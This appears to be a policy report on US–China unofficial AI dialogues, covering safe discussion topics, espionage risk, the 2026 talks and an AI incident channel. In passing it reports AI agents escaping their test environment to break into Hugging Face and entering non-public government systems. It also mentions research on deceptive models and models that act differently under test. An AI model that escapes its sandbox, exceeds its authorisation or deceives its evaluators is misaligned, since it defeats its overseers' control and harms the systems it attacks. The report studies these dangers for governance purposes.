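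Guest and Williams give several reasons why a government might object to disclosure. A rival that knows a country has strong AI defences against hacking can invest in a different kind of attack, and one that knows which critical systems are fragile can target them. A rival may also act more boldly once it is more certain of what it faces. The effect on an AI race is harder to predict. In one formal model, more information about competitors makes the race more dangerous, but in a later model this is true only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of finishing first.

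Governments sometimes reveal their capabilities on purpose, for example under arms-control agreements, and Guest and Williams don't count this as a leak. A professor can therefore create a security problem by mentioning in casual conversation a fact that an official could have announced as a confidence-building measure. A professor without a security clearance may not know which facts the government wants to keep secret.

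Information that one side leaks is intelligence for the other. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who supports official AI talks partly because they give Washington "visibility into where China is going". Chu added that Americans who cut themselves off would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument to make to Americans who doubt the value of talking, but it would give a Chinese scientist who read it a reason not to take part.

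### The topics IAPS recommends

Guest and Williams looked for subjects that would be worth discussing and unlikely to cause either problem. They arranged them in seven themes.

| Theme | What participants could discuss | Why the risk is low | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from outside audits, red teaming and risk assessments before release; frameworks that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Procedures make sense without private details of a model, and some of them make theft less likely | Explaining an audit so fully that it reveals a model's design or training data |
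| National rules | Whether one regulator works better than several; which risks a country can manage alone | Regulation is mostly public | Saying which dangers are most urgent, if the answer comes from unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines, new institutions, and risks that cross borders | The arguments need no secret evidence | Citing experiments on unreleased models |
| Non-proliferation | When researchers should withhold results; joint efforts to keep dangerous systems from third countries | Any small spread between the two countries should be outweighed by less spread elsewhere | Describing how a company protects its model files |
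| Details of the risks | How accidents or misuse might happen; what new published research implies | Everyone can already read the research | Describing problems in private systems |
| Technical safety methods | Keeping AI systems safe when they interact; stopping them from seeking power; detecting abnormal behaviour | These methods do little to make a system more useful | Details that depend on a particular system |
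| Safety evaluations | How much access auditors need; tests of whether a system could evade human oversight | A rival could not easily turn this kind of evasion into a weapon | Methods for testing offensive skills |

Most of these judgements depend on whether the information is already public. Discussing only public information is an easy rule to follow, but it excludes much of what an expert might travel to hear, and Guest and Williams accept that some discussions would be more productive with private evidence. A meeting about public material can still be useful. In 2024, for example, researchers published evidence that deceptive language models stayed deceptive after standard safety training. Two delegations could both have read the paper before meeting, but neither would have known how seriously the other took it.

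A careful speaker can still reveal something through emphasis. If one delegation keeps returning to cyberattacks, the other may guess that the first has seen alarming results in private. Giving several dangers equal time on the agenda would make such guesses less reliable.

Guest and Williams separate offensive skills, such as knowledge of biological weapons, from evasive ones, such as a system's ability to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. This important part of the list is now out of date, because the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed that the two can overlap. An agent that gets out of its test environment by exploiting a software flaw is both evading control and carrying out a cyberattack, so a rival could learn something about cyberattacks from a method for measuring evasion.

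### Which safety research could rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider joint research as well as conversation. The 22 researchers, who include Yoshua Bengio, judged four areas of work by asking whether cooperation would:

- make AI more dangerous everywhere
- help a rival improve relative to the leader
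- expose other sensitive information, such as the weak points of a power grid
- give a dishonest partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival relative to the leader | Exposes other secrets | Gives opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as standards and codes of practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
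| Verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of what systems can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols have the lowest risk ratings because they mostly set out what everyone already knows, although states and companies sometimes shape international standards to their own advantage. The ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has measured the risks. Bucknall and colleagues also did not compare the benefits of each area, so a low rating means that cooperation is fairly safe, but not necessarily that it is worthwhile.

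Permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, offer an encouraging precedent. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for them in the early 1960s. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the model, because developers apply them while training it.

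The two papers disagree most clearly about evaluations. Guest and Williams would let participants exchange technical details of tests for evasive skills, because a rival would struggle to use those skills against another country. Bucknall and colleagues worry more about the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model. A few years ago, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Such a technique would help a rival whatever skill the testers were measuring. Bucknall and colleagues therefore prefer to cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. Their rating also covers joint tests, in which a partner might get access to the model itself, whereas Guest and Williams consider only what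 people say at meetings.

They also differ about security measures. Guest and Williams warn against sharing any detail that would make a safeguard easier to get around. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find the flaws. Open development suits a tool that both governments must trust, while secrecy makes more sense for the safeguards on one company's servers. The papers agree on most other subjects, but the people who worked on them overlap. Siddiqui advised on the first and co-led the second, which also has an IAPS researcher as a co-author.

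### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is partly a guide to making the model better at it, because testers often prompt or retrain the model to bring out the skill. A hostile developer could also use the test scores to check whether its own efforts were working. Some governments may even prefer that a rival be unable to measure its own offensive capabilities, because uncertain capabilities are harder to plan around.

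The track-two group that met in Thailand faced this problem because it planned to take up generative AI and chemical and biological weapons next, according to the former senior US official who spoke to DefenseScoop. By the reasoning of both papers, the group could safely discuss who should test models, at what stage, and what a developer should do after an alarming result, but should leave out the test questions, the methods for drawing out the skill and any unpublished scores. In the Brookings podcast, Edelman wondered whether even the two presidents could discuss something as sensitive as AI and biology.

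Tests for loss of control are easier to discuss, but still carry some risk. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that, at a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie proposed technical exchanges on how to evaluate this danger. He also proposed exchanges on models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on how to build sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test models. Sharing general principles for sandboxes would help both countries, but a full description of one lab's sandbox could also help a model break out or an intruder break in.

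Sheehan has also suggested that the two sides work in parallel, each describing its own evaluations and safeguards without demanding a concession in return. Brookings adopted this idea for the official talks. Working this way should reduce the pressure to disclose, because a delegation with nothing it can safely share on a subject could listen instead.

Joint testing would be much harder to arrange. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in the same country, yet Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the two companies only "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Secure computing environments might eventually help, since early trials suggest that evaluators can run a test while keeping its data private.

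### Reporting an incident

Bucknall and colleagues put standards for incident reports among the low-risk protocols. Experts can agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be and who should hear about it without revealing secrets. The low-risk rating applies only to the standards. A completed report might identify an unreleased model, show what it can do and describe an unfixed software flaw.

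Public reports avoid this problem but miss a lot. Existing incident databases rely on news articles, and Bucknall and colleagues think data on private incidents may be crucial for estimating risk. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the system Washington and Beijing were exploring in September 2026 was meant for incidents that threaten national security. Those are probably the incidents a government would most like to hide.

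At the October event, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing" as a modest start. The two sides would exchange limited information about incidents that worry them, beginning with public facts, without first negotiating exactly what each must disclose. The Hugging Face break-in would suit such a discussion. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agent, so experts from both countries would have something to contribute. They could compare how quickly people noticed the problem and whom they called, and leave out the details of the attack.

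In an emergency, a government could disclose even less in a warning. It might say that an AI system was acting without authorisation on certain networks, that nobody had ordered an attack, and which traffic to block. The recipient could act on this without knowing the model's name or why it had failed but, as in the role-play about the dead pilot, might not believe that the attack was an accident. The system's test records could make the denial more credible, but a government would be reluctant to share them, so it would help if the two sides agreed in advance which records they could show.

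### Checking limits on computing power

A limit on the computing power used to train a model would be little use if neither government could check that the other was complying. Bucknall and colleagues think research on checking methods is relatively safe because confirming a claim reveals less than an open-ended investigation. An inspector can check whether a data centre contains more chips than its owner declared without seeing what the chips are doing. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, followed a similar principle by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution.

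An inspector walking through a data centre would see its security systems and might learn where the hardware was vulnerable. Instruments built into the chips could reduce the need for visits, and some proposed designs would work without details of the chip they monitor. These methods are still immature and would have to resist physical tampering. If two rivals developed them together, one might hide a flaw that let it fake compliance later. Open-source development would make such a flaw easier to find, and occasional checks on chip shipments would provide a second source of evidence.

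Researching a method also reveals less than using it. Scientists could test a measuring device on an ordinary university cluster without revealing anything about the most advanced systems. The Semipalatinsk seismologists worked under a similar limit, since they were not allowed to record Soviet nuclear tests. If governments later used the device on a frontier developer, they would learn roughly how much computing power the developer had, which is a strong clue to its capabilities. Unofficial experts can help design such an exchange of information, but only governments can agree to it.

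Governments may not want to negotiate limits on AI for some time. When someone at the October event asked James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, he replied, "The short answer is no." China Daily reports that Lewis thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and that he preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. These are reasons not to negotiate limits now, but research might still supply some of the missing data.

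### Risks to the people who attend

Guest and Williams don't discuss the risk that people who attend a dialogue will be spied on, but participants are well aware of it. The former official who expected Chinese intelligence to hear about every meeting told DefenseScoop, "We actually want to impart information." Jack Shanahan, a retired general in the same group, said he understood the critics and could be cynical himself, but he thought the dialogue was worth trying and entered every meeting "with my eyes wide open".

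These replies are convincing about what participants choose to say, but they don't cover a careless remark at dinner, the files on a laptop, or a friendly approach from a stranger six months later. Company staff are more exposed than retired officials because more of what they know is current, and Guest and Williams note that developers may be wary of sending them for that reason.

To limit legal risks, universities and governments may ask academics to look into a foreign colleague's military links before a trip, check the colleague's institution against sanctions lists and consult the US Commerce Department's list of controlled items. Under American export rules, telling a foreigner about controlled technology can count as an export even if no goods change hands, though published information is generally exempt. IAPS's preference for public material therefore also gives participants some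 legal protection.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks take account of the particular technology. A researcher could pass them all and still give away a sensitive testing method, or discuss a harmless subject and fail one because of a colleague's employer. The checks have not stopped cooperation in general. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety.

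Visas and careers are harder to protect. Besides future travel, Xiao is concerned about regulatory and reputational trouble for participants and their employers, and she says opportunities for direct contact have become increasingly limited. She does not cite anyone who lost a visa or a job over a dialogue, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Meeting in a third country means participants don't have to enter a rival's country, but an employer or a security officer may still ask what they said when they return home.

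The debate in Washington about AI talks with China does not divide cleanly by party, according to Semafor, so a change of government would not necessarily make an American participant safer. Chinese participants may be suspected at home of saying too much and abroad of speaking for their government.

Shanahan had already retired when he joined his dialogue in about 2020, so he had relatively little to lose. A young engineer at a frontier lab could be risking a job or a future visa by joining a few days of talks. If those risks keep such engineers away, fewer secrets will probably leak, but the participants will also know less about the systems they are discussing.

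## Influence: did unofficial talks change what governments did?

Experts who join an unofficial dialogue despite these risks usually hope to affect policy. Whether they succeed depends on counterfactual influence, the difference between what governments did and what they would have done without the intermediary. This is harder to observe than access (officials listened) or uptake (an intermediary's idea or wording can be seen in an official act or text).

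Access to officials and apparent uptake of a proposal do not prove influence. Suppose experts propose a hotline for AI accidents in March and brief a minister in April, and two governments announce a hotline in September. If the ministry had already settled on the same plan in February, the experts had no influence on the decision. If it would otherwise have come up with the idea a year later, they brought the hotline forward, which could matter a great deal if there was an accident in the meantime. Experts can also have influence without uptake, for instance by persuading a minister to drop a clause that the other side would have rejected, a change nobody could detect from the final text.

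### Five claims behind the case for unofficial dialogue

The argument that unofficial talks on AI improve what governments do rests on five claims:

1. Officials lack knowledge that they need in order to make good agreements about AI.
2. Unofficial talks produce useful ideas that officials would not have produced themselves.
3. Those ideas reach the people who decide.
4. The ideas change what governments agree.
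5. The agreements change what governments and companies do.

Someone who thought each of the five claims was 80% likely, provided that the earlier ones held, would put the probability of all five at about 33%. That could still justify the dialogues, because a few meetings cost very little compared with the accidents they are meant to prevent. The dialogues can also be useful even if one of the claims fails, since an official who understands AI better may make better decisions at home.

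There is good evidence that officials lack knowledge. The glossaries and crisis exercises are examples of work that governments had not done together. The evidence that ideas reach officials comes mostly from participants' own accounts. It is much less certain whether those ideas change agreements, or whether agreements change conduct.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
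| A participant's recollection | That a contact took place, and how it seemed to someone who was there | Participants seldom see the government's other sources of advice, and they naturally remember their own part best |
| Similar wording | That the idea was already in circulation | Officials may have taken it from a common source or thought of it themselves |
| The order of events | Which explanations are impossible | Many things happen before any agreement |
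| Government records | Which advice officials read and discussed | They often stay secret for decades, and officials may cite advice that suits a decision they have already made |
| Statistics on many cases | Whether one kind of diplomacy tends to accompany success | Nobody assigns diplomats to disputes at random |
| Polls of practitioners | What experienced people expect | Expectations can be wrong |

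### A statistical study and a poll

The best-known statistical comparison of the tracks is a 2010 article on mediation by the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt, published in the *Journal of Peace Research*. Böhmelt examined many past attempts by outsiders to mediate conflicts and estimated how the chance of success varied with the kind of mediator, allowing for other features of the dispute. Official mediators did better than unofficial ones working alone, which fits the idea that governments have more resources and leverage. Efforts that combined official and unofficial mediation did better still.

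Mediators choose their disputes, however, which can distort the comparison. Suppose official and unofficial mediators are equally skilled, and both settle 60% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones. If four-fifths of the officials' disputes are easy, they will settle 52% overall. If four-fifths of the unofficial mediators' disputes are hard, because they go where governments can't or won't, they will settle only 28%. A researcher can correct for this only by measuring how hard each dispute was. The good results of combined efforts may have a similar explanation, since parties who are ready to settle probably attract every kind of mediator.

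The AI dialogues also differ from mediation in that there is usually no third party between the Americans and the Chinese, and no war to end. Böhmelt's result is a reason to expect more from unofficial talks that accompany official ones than from talks that replace them, but it gives no estimate of how much more.

In Kimmel's 2026 poll, former US officials and track-two participants gave each topic two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress, and one for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The officials had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The track-two group was more optimistic than the officials and considered the topics more urgent.

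Four topics came out best when Kimmel combined the two scores:

- the risk that current or near-future models help someone use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or explosives
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align.

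Each group had only six or seven people, so one person changing a score from 2 to 4 would move the average by about 0.3 points, and small differences between topics mean little. No former Chinese officials took part, although progress depends on Beijing as much as on Washington. Kimmel drew the topics partly from news coverage of the planned dialogue, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already named the danger from non-state actors in May. The high score for that topic therefore doesn't show that experts had the idea before officials did.

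The poll is better evidence of how far apart the two groups are. If former officials think most topics are hopeless, an unofficial group that brings them a long list will probably lose their attention. Kimmel concludes that the AI safety community needs to adapt its message to people who have spent years in difficult talks with China.

### Agreements that changed little

Governments sometimes sign agreements and then do not keep or use them. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the United States and China agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal companies' secrets and give its own firms an advantage. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". In early 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on a telephone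 line that the two militaries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Official talks can also stop when they are most needed. China suspended several military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

Kimmel chose these cases as warnings, so they are not a fair sample. A crisis call that worked might stay secret, and some agreements, such as the ABM Treaty, clearly restrain governments. But most promises about AI would be about as hard to check as the hacking pledge.

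If both countries have kept people in charge of nuclear decisions since the presidents' 2024 statement, that doesn't prove the statement had an effect. They may have intended to do so all along.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The US–China AI talks of 2026 are the most important recent test of whether unofficial ideas change agreements. The main steps were these:

- 13–15 May: Trump visits Beijing, and China's foreign ministry announces that the presidents have agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Bessent expects talks to start within four to eight weeks, as Concordia AI's newsletter reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.
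- 24 July: after Trump says that the leaders will discuss AI, the foreign ministry replies that China is willing to carry out what they agreed, according to Yicai's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026).
- About 20 September: officials hold their first AI talks, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive.
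- 23–25 September: Xi makes a state visit to Washington. The governments announce the AI dialogue, a November date for its next exchange, and the channel for AI incidents.
- 10 November: Bessent sets out what Washington expects from the dialogue in a speech in New York.
- 19 November: Trump and Xi meet for an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.
- 20 November: Bessent announces the understanding about humans and military AI in a television interview.

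The first talks took place about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit, more than twice the longest wait Bessent had forecast. The two governments described the purpose of the talks differently from the start. Bessent said in May that they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no details, while China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

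### Did the November round take place?

There is no public evidence that officials held a separate round of the AI dialogue in November. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, after the Shenzhen meeting, Abiri's column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next exchange as due that month.

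China's commerce ministry publicised a video meeting of the new US–China Board of Trade on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Since it announced a video call about tariffs, it would probably also have announced a round of talks that the two presidents had promised, though the governments could have met quietly.

Alternatively, the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the "exchange" both had promised. Neither had said who would take part. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that conversation counts, the governments kept their promise, but the technical experts who might have worked out the details never met.

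The only new result reported is the understanding about military AI, and that report comes from the American side. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account does not mention weapons, a new agreement or a round of the dialogue.

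Bessent also described the understanding in several different ways, as quoted by AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term "super intelligence". He then said that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first version of the rule, because no person takes part in the decision to fire, but it would satisfy the last, because shooting down a missile does not launch a major operation.

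*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent called the understanding a main achievement of Trump's trip, just as he had called the planned AI talks a main achievement of the May summit. He has an interest in presenting both as successes.

### What the experts had proposed

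Some official announcements resemble earlier unofficial proposals. One source of such proposals is the U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy, run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund. It met for the eighth time in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the American delegation, and Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led the Chinese one. The delegations published their recommendations in the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

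| What officials announced or described in 2026 | A similar earlier proposal | Reason to doubt that officials needed it |
|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | The digital-economy delegations asked for official talks on AI safety and security in October 2025. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked for official talks to resume in January 2026. | The governments had already held such talks in 2024 |
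| A channel for AI incidents | Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggested ways to communicate about AI incidents on 12 May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting and early warning on 14 May. | Crisis hotlines are a familiar idea, and the two militaries already had one |
| Exchanges on testing advanced models before release (Bessent's expectation) | The digital-economy delegations recommended working on testing methods that are compatible across the two countries | The US government was already testing models, and China's public summary did not list this subject |
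| Human involvement in military decisions (Bessent's account) | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by 2024 that people should oversee AI-enabled weapons | Both governments had already endorsed some form of human control |

The digital-economy delegations made six recommendations on AI, and only the request for official talks clearly matches anything the two governments announced. Neither government has announced a promise not to launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres, or joint work at the UN on red lines. There is also no sign of the proposed talks on training data or joint research on medical AI.

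The delegations also wanted a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading labs and AI safety experts, "not subject to bilateral pressures". The governments instead held their first AI talks inside the trade consultations, where a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt them.

The incident channel is the most concrete item in the September announcement, but the delegations did not recommend one. Their closest recommendation was a general request for "contact points" that would survive changes of government. Xiao and Cai are a more plausible source. They published their proposals during the week of the Beijing summit, too late to affect it much but four months before the announcement in Washington.

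These proposals are also less independent than they appear in the table. Xiao was a member of the Chinese digital-economy delegation, takes part in the dialogue with Brookings, and wrote one of the two May proposals. If one person raises the same idea in three places, it can seem to have wide agreement. But someone with so many contacts is also well placed to carry an idea to officials. Xiao may have done so, though nothing public confirms it.

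The National Committee clearly has access. Bessent gave his 10 November speech to its members and mentioned, among other subjects, the testing of advanced models, which the dialogue had recommended a year earlier. That might reflect the dialogue's influence, but cabinet secretaries often choose friendly audiences for speeches written by their own staff.

The best sign of a link between experts and officials comes from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. This social media account, which belongs to China's state broadcaster, spoke in the autumn to leading participants in track-two talks and to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. It then listed three realistic subjects for November:

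- how to classify AI risks and grade their severity
- which incidents each government must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if it fails to
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard

The first two subjects closely match Xiao's proposals in May to discuss terminology, risk frameworks and incident communication. But the only statement the article attributes to the person on the negotiating side is that time was short and both countries planned to make progress on specific issues. The list that follows could have come from that person, the track-two participants or the writer, so it is weak evidence of what was on the official agenda.

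### Other reasons the governments had

Anthropic's Mythos model might explain why Trump and Xi agreed in May to talk. It had appeared in April and was unusually good at hacking, and a major Chinese foreign policy think tank cited it during the summit week as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. Such a model would also fit Bessent's concern about non-state actors. Two incidents involving OpenAI came too late to explain the agreement. One of the company's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June, and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

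The summer's incidents are a much better explanation for the channel that followed in September. They gave officials a concrete example of an AI system attacking computers that its developer had not told it to attack. A government that sees such an attack coming from a rival's territory needs a quick way to ask whether it was deliberate. Officials could have reached this conclusion from the news, without help from Xiao or Cai. Both explanations can be true, because officials looking for a solution after an accident may choose one that experts have already described.

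Appeals from the industry probably mattered less. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation in the weeks before the Washington summit. These appeals, like the July letter from AI company employees about pacing development, may have made AI more urgent to the two presidents. But the governments announced no new regulation and no work on slowing development, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

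Trade bargaining explains the form of the talks best. The two countries' chief trade negotiators also led the first AI discussion. According to Global Times, the same round covered mutual tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. Negotiators who need a successful summit have a reason to include an AI dialogue, which costs neither country money and requires no change in the law. Trade explains less well why the governments chose an incident channel rather than, for example, joint research on medicine.

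The presidents' own support was probably necessary. China Daily reported that Kyle Chan, speaking at the Brookings event in October, said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China", even if the dialogue began modestly. But the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. An agreement to exchange views and report incidents is roughly what one would expect when one president wants safeguards and the other doesn't want to be bound by them.

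These explanations account for most of what the governments made public. The presidents' willingness explains why talks resumed, the trade negotiations explain who led them, and the summer's incidents explain the channel. Unofficial experts could have contributed most to the details, such as what counts as an incident and whom to call. The governments have published almost none of these details, so any influence the experts had is more likely to be in private drafts than in the announcements.

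### Two years of unofficial talks

The two years between the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the Beijing summit of May 2026 offer a rough comparison. Officials held no AI talks in that time, although the presidents made their nuclear statement. Unofficial talks continued throughout, including the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the digital-economy dialogue and the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

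The governments resumed official talks only after Trump and Xi had begun a series of summits and their trade negotiators were meeting regularly. If unofficial dialogue were enough to start official dialogue, the governments should have resumed talks sooner. This suggests that unofficial talks had little effect on whether or when the governments talked.

In October 2025, the digital-economy delegations called track-two conversations "even more indispensable" because they were often the only place for serious discussion. They recommended preserving the dialogues and formally linking them to official talks in 2026. Their view is reasonable, though people who run and attend dialogues can be expected to hold it. Unofficial talks might keep proposals and personal contacts ready until leaders want them.

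In 2026, the governments took four months to hold a first discussion. They should have been able to start faster if the unofficial talks had already done much of the groundwork. In the autumn, Yuyuan Tantian still listed the definition of a "major risk" as something the two sides had to settle, although the Brookings and Tsinghua experts had already published their glossaries of AI risk. Either the officials had not used this work or they found it insufficient, perhaps because the experts had not tried to agree on shared definitions.

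The preparation may still have helped in ways that outsiders cannot see. An official who had read the glossaries might avoid a confused first meeting, and personal contacts are easier to keep than to rebuild. But nobody can observe how the 2026 talks would have gone after two years of complete silence, and too many other things changed to determine from this one case whether the preparation helped.

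### Will the incident channel change anything?

It is too early to know whether the 2026 agreements will change what the two governments do. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what kind of incident it covers or what the recipient of a warning should do. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack common criteria for reporting an incident, and that one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

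The wider relationship remains nearly as competitive as before. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those rented in overseas data centres. The day after the meeting, Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also insisted that this competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

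A government will use the channel only if it thinks admitting a problem is safer than hiding it. After an accident like the one at Hugging Face, the company might not tell its government for weeks, and the government might prefer to keep quiet about a weakness in its leading lab. Yuyuan Tantian suggested rules with a list of reportable events, a deadline and some consequence for silence, which would make delay harder. The rules would also let researchers compare the incidents governments reported with those that came to light in other ways, if the governments agreed to disclose how often they used the channel.
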